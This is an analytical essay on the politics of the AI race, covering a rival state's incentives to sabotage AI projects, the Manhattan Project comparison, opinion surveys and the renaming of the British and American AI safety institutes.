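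Good intentions are not enough even when the rival believes in them. If the builders have a 20 per cent risk of losing control of their machine, a rival that trusts them almost completely still faces an expected loss of 11.6, more than twice what it would lose by launching a cyberattack. The builders can avoid the attack only by convincing the rival that they are competent as well. If it believes the risk is 5 per cent, its expected loss falls to 4.4 and it does better to leave them alone. Builders whom the rival distrusts gain almost nothing from the same safety work, because the rival fears a machine that stays under their control.

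The table also assumes that an attack removes the whole danger. If a cyberattack removed only a fifth of it, the rival would no longer attack the trusted builders in the right-hand column, because it would gain about 2.3 and lose 5. It would still attack the other two. If a missile strike removed only half the danger, the rival would lose more than it gained, even against builders in the bottom row. A government that wants to avoid sabotage can therefore make its computers harder to destroy, but a government bent on domination would do the same.

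On Yudkowsky's view of the danger, a rival's trust in the builders hardly changes its expected loss. If the builders are 95 per cent likely to lose control of a superintelligence, the rival's expected loss is nearly 48 even when it thinks they are almost certainly benevolent, and it would expect to lose less by ending the project with a missile strike.

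## How the weapons comparison affects opinion and policy

A government deciding whether to sabotage a rival's AI project has to guess what the builders intend, and the things people compare AI to can influence that guess. According to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), analysts have likened AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, but the comparison with nuclear weapons seems to have prevailed. In February 2025 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

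### Point by point

The table compares the wartime project with the leading American AI companies of 2026.

| | Manhattan Project | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who started it | The government, at scientists' urging | Private founders |
| Who paid | Taxpayers | Investors and customers |
| Secrecy | Almost total until Hiroshima | Secret methods, public products |
| Product | A bomb | Models with many uses |
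| Scarce materials | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips for training, but almost nothing for copying a model |
| Civilian uses | None for the bomb, several for the science behind it | Most of the business |
| Understanding | A theory that explained how the bomb would work | Little ability to predict what a new model will do |

Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*, a newspaper column from autumn 2026, treats the first two rows as decisive. The American government began the atomic project, supervised it and controlled the technology afterwards, whereas private companies have developed AI without public oversight. The contrast is real, but the column overstates how responsible the wartime government was. Most members of Congress funded the project without knowing its purpose, and Harry Truman learned what it was for only after he became president in April 1945. The idea for the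 bomb also came from outside the government. *Narratives as catalysts of catastrophic trajectories*, an essay on LessWrong, credits Szilárd and Einstein's letter to Roosevelt with starting the project.

The Manhattan Project had one advantage that AI companies lack. The government controlled it, so Roosevelt or Truman could have stopped it with an order. When an interviewer asked Altman whether he would press a button that paused his company and all its competitors, he replied that they would need "things like antitrust exemptions" before they could discuss it. The column mocks this as a lawyer's answer, but competitors who agree to hold back a product may well be breaking the law.

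The secrecy of the Manhattan Project also limited dissent among its scientists, which is one reason an essay in Common Dreams, a progressive news outlet, argues against a second one. By his own account, Joseph Rotblat had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving the project. By contrast, when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he said on social media that the company and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives, and newspapers around the world reported his statement.

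The blogger Sebastian Spicker thinks the comparison fails mainly because a bomb has one purpose and a language model has many. He argues that people could have chosen not to build the bomb, but that giving up language models would mean losing their uses in medicine and education. This is a good argument against banning all language models, but a weaker one against limiting the most powerful ones, because hospitals could keep using the models they already have.

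A limit on the number of chips used to train an AI model would be harder to enforce than controls on uranium. More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went to the sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced uranium and plutonium, and nobody has since built a nuclear bomb without such material. AI developers also depend on a scarce product, since very few factories can make the most advanced chips. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer chips. If the number needed halved every year, a limit that was strict enough today would have to be cut to 1/32 of its original level within five years.

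The physicists also knew more about their product, though less than the column implies in saying that the government understood "the exact nature of the science". Before the first atomic test in July 1945, scientists at Los Alamos bet on the size of the explosion, with guesses ranging from nothing to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT. The winning guess was 18,000 tons, somewhat below the true figure. But they could use physics to check their worst fear, that the bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. Oppenheimer consulted colleagues, reviewed their calculations and decided to go on. No AI developer can do a similar calculation to show that a future model will stay under control.

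The column says that only a few physicists had that fear, whereas "all" of AI's inventors and leaders admit that AI may cause a physical disaster. This is an exaggeration, since Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on the methods behind current AI, has dismissed the danger of extinction for years.

### Money and momentum

The historian Adam Tooze sees the main difference as financial. In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, a post about his *Financial Times* column on the subject, Tooze (2026) says the AI race is driven by "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". He repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash, whereas a halt to AI development in 2026 might.

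If Tooze is right, the weapons comparison makes AI look easier to stop than it is. Politicians who wanted to halt it would face angry investors and perhaps a recession, as well as military rivals. But the Manhattan Project had no shareholders and still continued after Germany's defeat, so removing the profits from AI would not necessarily stop the race to build it.

Tooze also distrusts the comparison because he finds it too comforting. People who compare AI with the nuclear arms race know that humanity survived that race, and they talk about the Manhattan Project more than about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He thinks this leads them to underestimate how new the present situation is.

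In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's security centre CISAC, objects to equating AI with the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack, and warns that this could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. Its subtitle suggests nuclear winter as a better comparison, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the war. Damage from AI might similarly build up slowly across many institutions, and a government watching only for a sudden disaster would miss it.

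### One person's decision

Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison useful in one respect. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, and she compares this "sole authority" with the power of Altman or Amodei to release a model. Releasing a model does not kill people directly, but users could later use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons. In both cases she sees a danger in leaving so much to one person. Some members of Congress want to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and most Americans are uncomfortable with that power, according to polls.

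The comparison is inexact, because a missile cannot be called back, while a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, though not one whose weights it has published. A chief executive also answers to a board. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and the company's chief scientist reportedly told another director that Altman should not have "his finger on the button". Within five days Altman was back in charge and most of the directors had agreed to leave. Gibbons's point is therefore stronger than a board's formal powers would suggest.

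She also quotes two experts who say that nothing in the nuclear world is comparable to the public release of a general-purpose capability that users can improve. Lessons from nuclear command can help in deciding who should approve a release, but they are little help in judging what users will do with it.

### The same history, opposite policies

Writers who find the comparison apt disagree about what to do. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that Americans should take the AI companies from their owners without compensation. He says the owners hold "a weapon of mass destruction" and does not trust them to tell the truth about their products. He also expects AI to destroy many office jobs and thinks it is becoming embedded in the security services. He sees the choice between public and private control of AI as a question of sovereignty.

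Ackerman also attacks a bill drafted by Anthropic that would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people. That is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal. But his objection is relevant to who should set the threshold. Chauncey Starr thought that in a democracy the public should decide how much risk to accept, whereas this threshold is being proposed by a company for its own product.

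Ackerman wants the government to use the Defense Production Act, which authorises the priority ratings that the US-China commission recommended for AI supplies. But the act's power to requisition property lapsed in 1953, and the US constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Congress could pass a new law to nationalise the companies, but it probably could not make them hand over everything without payment.

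Ackerman's plan also conflicts with one of his own fears, because a government that owned the companies could give their models to the same security services. He would also need strong limits on how officials used AI, such as the safeguards against coups that Davidson and his co-authors propose, because a change of ownership would not provide them.

In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, draws a milder lesson from the same comparison. He points out that private companies may not build, own or sell nuclear weapons, and that civilian nuclear work takes place under an elaborate international system. Yet governments require almost nothing of AI companies, even though Amodei has written that the most powerful systems may come to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material.

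The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made the US government the owner of all fissile material in the country, resembles Ackerman's plan. A 1954 law that let companies run reactors under licence is closer to Daalder's. Licensing was easier for reactors than it would be for AI, because a reactor and a bomb are different machines, while the same AI model may help both a hospital and a hacker.

Other writers look to the Manhattan Project for advice on winning the AI race. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) says those lessons concern talent and steady research funding, and warns that the United States is forgetting them. The US-China commission wanted large government contracts. A person who accepts that AI is like the atomic bomb could therefore support seizing AI companies, licensing them or paying them to go faster.

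Another essay in Common Dreams rejects the usual objections to the comparison, arguing that critics exaggerate the importance of AI leaders' profits and of some enthusiasts' wish for machines to succeed humanity. It mainly compares AI's leaders to Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist who calculated that a nuclear war might kill 160 million Americans and thought most survivors could still lead happy lives. It says that AI's leaders, like Kahn, calmly discuss a catastrophe that they are helping to bring about. The essay concludes that scientists have considerable influence over such work and a responsibility to use that influence.

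Some people hope that an AI disaster would frighten governments into cooperating, as Hiroshima supposedly did. The historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, doubts that even a disaster on that scale would be enough. The nuclear record supports him. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the plan failed, and the two superpowers did not limit their arsenals until 1972.

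### People who gain from the comparison

The comparison can also help raise money. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up, according to a *New Yorker* investigation described in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026). When asked for evidence, he reportedly said, "I've heard things." Officials investigated and found no such project, and one later called the claim a sales pitch.

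Altman used the comparison differently with other audiences. Over dinner in 2019, he told a reporter that the bomb project had been on the scale OpenAI aspired to, according to Fox Business' *Tech giant Sam Altman compares powerful AI research* (2023). The *New Yorker* reports that he stressed national competition to officials, but spoke of danger and international coordination to people worried about safety. Financial Express' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sparks debate* reports that in March 2026 he suggested AGI might be better as a government project, though he thought nationalisation unlikely.

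Alexandr Wang changed his emphasis even faster. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War", as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports. Less than two months later, he and his co-authors warned in "Superintelligence Strategy" that an American Manhattan Project for AI would provoke sabotage. The two positions are compatible if he wanted the United States to lead without trying to dominate. However, a reader in Beijing might have paid more attention to the advertisement.

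Cold War experts also had mixed motives. In *Strange Stability*, the historian Benjamin Wilson describes scientists who advised the government and publicly argued for arms control while privately working for weapons-makers. Matias (2026), in a review of the same name, finds many parallels with current debates on AI. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* goes further and accuses the industry of setting the terms of the debate, since both warnings and boasts advertise the technology's power. Such motives are a good reason to ask for evidence, but they do not show that the warnings are false, because a person can profit from a true warning.

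### What surveys and experiments have found

There is little evidence that comparing AI to a weapon changes anyone's opinion. The best-known experiment on arms-race messages is from June 2018. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, ran it as part of a survey of 2,000 American adults and published the results in 2019. It worked as follows:

1. All the participants read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China.
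2. A control group read nothing more. Each of the others read one of three short news articles. The first wanted heavy American investment to stay ahead of China and quoted a security official. The second warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.
3. The participants rated two statements. One supported more American investment in military AI, even if it made the arms race worse. The other supported cooperation with China, even if it cost the United States some of its advantages.

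Zhang and Dafoe report in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* that the articles made little difference, except for the one quoting Musk. People who read that article agreed significantly more with cooperation than with military investment, while the other groups supported both about equally.

Even that result is uncertain. The article quoting Hawking contained the same warning about war but did not have the same effect, so readers may have been responding to Musk, or the result may have been due to chance. With three articles and two statements, there were six chances to find an effect. If none of the articles had any effect, the usual statistical test would still show at least one about a quarter of the time, assuming the tests were independent.

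The experiment also could not measure the effect of calling AI development an arms race, because all participants, including the control group, had already read that it was one. To measure that, researchers would have to give some participants the same facts without the military language.

In the same survey, participants rated how likely 15 global dangers were and how much harm they would do, on a scale from 0 (minimal) to 4 (catastrophic). Weapons of mass destruction had the highest average rating for harm, 3.04, and AI had the second lowest, 2.29 (GovAI, *Appendix C*). Americans in 2018 evidently did not think of AI as a kind of atomic bomb, but that was four years before ChatGPT, and they may think differently now.

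Psychologists have tested how metaphors affect opinion on other subjects. In 2011 Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky found that people who read about crime as a "beast" attacking a city were more likely to recommend tougher policing than people who read about it as a "virus". Another team ran a similar experiment in 2014 and found no such effect. A single metaphor may sometimes change an opinion, but the effect is probably not large or reliable.

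More recent surveys have asked what people think about AI without testing a weapons message. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment on whether people prefer rules from governments or companies, and rules that favour safety or innovation. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI that varied in how deadly they were and how much control humans kept. Support was much higher among people who thought AI beneficial and, to the researchers' surprise, among those who saw greater risks in it.

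One explanation for this result is that people who think AI is dangerous want their own army to have it before an enemy does. If so, campaigners who call AI a weapon, hoping to frighten people into restraint, could instead persuade them to support an arms programme. But the survey shows only that the two opinions are correlated. People who think AI is powerful may expect both greater dangers and better armies, without either expectation causing the other.

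American polls from 2026 seem to conflict on how much voters care about beating China. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats thought it important for the United States to lead in AI. RAND asked people to rate the importance of American dominance from 0 to 10 and concluded, in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, that the public broadly shared the White House's view of a race. But in April, Change Research found that most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead (*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Jones (2026) reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* that safeguards were also more popular than leading China in technology in a March poll. The sponsor of that poll represents musicians, actors and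 writers, and its members want limits on AI.

Much of the disagreement comes from what the questions asked. A person asked only whether leadership matters can say yes without giving up safety. Change Research made people choose between the two, and many who value both evidently value safety more. Politicians who point to public support for winning the race are therefore citing answers to a question that didn't require this choice.

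### The risks of race rhetoric

Talk of a race could influence governments even if it doesn't sway the public. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University distinguish the dangers of talking about a race from those of having one. Talk alone can make countries feel insecure and less willing to discuss safety with each other. If a real race follows, developers have a reason to cut precautions. If somebody wins, very few people may end up holding power, and the losers may fight to prevent this. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) accepts this argument and adds that, in practice, an AI race was already under way.

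Words can have this effect because each side has to guess what the other will do. In a trust dilemma like the one Katzke and Futerman describe, a state might do best to hold back as long as it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will too. If speeches about an AI war lower the state's estimate from 40 per cent to 30, it should start racing, even if its rival's AI work hasn't changed.

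In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China was trying to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world, and that Americans who acted as if it were could help to create such an effort. A 2017 search for a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" found none, which fits his argument but is not evidence of what China has done since.

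Supporters of a race reply that the competition is real. China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and its companies sell models that compete with American ones. When Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a moratorium on new data centres, Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) objected that a moratorium would give America's rivals a dangerous advantage. The magazine is also critical of the Pentagon, and it supported Anthropic's warnings about surveillance and killer robots.

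This reply shows that there is competition over products, chips and military uses, which Ó hÉigeartaigh need not deny, but not that either government expects to win permanent control over the other. In Katzke and Futerman's argument, that expectation is what makes a race so dangerous. Two countries can compete for decades to sell cars or aircraft without either fearing for its survival. People who call both situations a "race" make ordinary competition look like a contest for permanent control.

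American politicians regularly use the AI race as an argument against regulation. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said that beating China meant out-innovating it and not burdening developers with European-style rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" to describe how officials and companies cite national security to justify giving up rules at home. When a reporter asked Trump in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he replied that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026).

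It is harder to show that the rhetoric caused the policy. Cruz has opposed many kinds of regulation that have nothing to do with China, and he might have opposed this one anyway. President Biden also wanted to keep advanced AI from China, for fear of cyberattacks and military uses, but in 2023 he ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. Both presidents treated China as a rival, so the rivalry alone does not explain their different approaches to regulation.

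### How a comparison can shape law

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in *AI is Like…* (2023), a review of how such comparisons affect policy. He describes five stages at which a comparison can matter. It can influence what engineers build, what scholars study, which problems reach the political agenda, how officials frame their options, and how legislators and judges respond. He also gives examples from internet law, where the choice of analogy affected the rules.

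If officials think of AI as a weapon, they may send the problem to defence and intelligence agencies, which will look for enemies and thieves. If they think of it as a medicine, they may send it to a regulator that requires trials before sale. Even if both understand the technology, the agencies might overlook a model that gives bad medical advice, and the regulator might overlook spies. Maas warns against using any analogy without thinking about what it leaves out.

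His review is better at explaining how a comparison could affect policy than at measuring how often it does. Officials sometimes choose a policy first and then look for a comparison to defend it. The nuclear comparison is especially useful to them because they can use it to argue for a race, a treaty or a seizure.

### The renamed safety institutes

In 2025 Britain and the United States removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Both countries had announced the institutes in November 2023 to test advanced models. On 14 February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at a security conference in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. On 3 June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed his department's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

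The British institute was to concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse. It set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and the government said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But it had studied weapons and cyberattacks from the beginning, and its chairman, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had always been on security. It also kept working on risks other than deliberate misuse, including whether people could lose control of AI, and in July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research.

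The American centre's orders changed more. Lutnick told it to examine foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses and to oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American products. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. This is useful to buyers, but the centre was now comparing national competitors as well as looking for dangers. It remained part of the government's standards agency, and American companies still voluntarily gave it access to their models.

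The British and American institutes also kept working together. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described how testers from both institutes had found weaknesses in its systems, which the company then repaired. Looking for ways around a model's safeguards is much the same work whether an institute has "safety" or "security" in its name.

The new names are weak evidence that the weapons comparison drove policy. Kyle spoke three days after J. D. Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" at a summit in Paris, so the British government may have wanted to please Washington. It may also have thought that voters would more readily pay for protection from criminals than for research into hypothetical machines. The American change came from an administration that disliked regulation in general. Both governments kept the testing of dangerous abilities but dropped or played down subjects,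 above all bias, that do not fit the idea of AI as an enemy's weapon.
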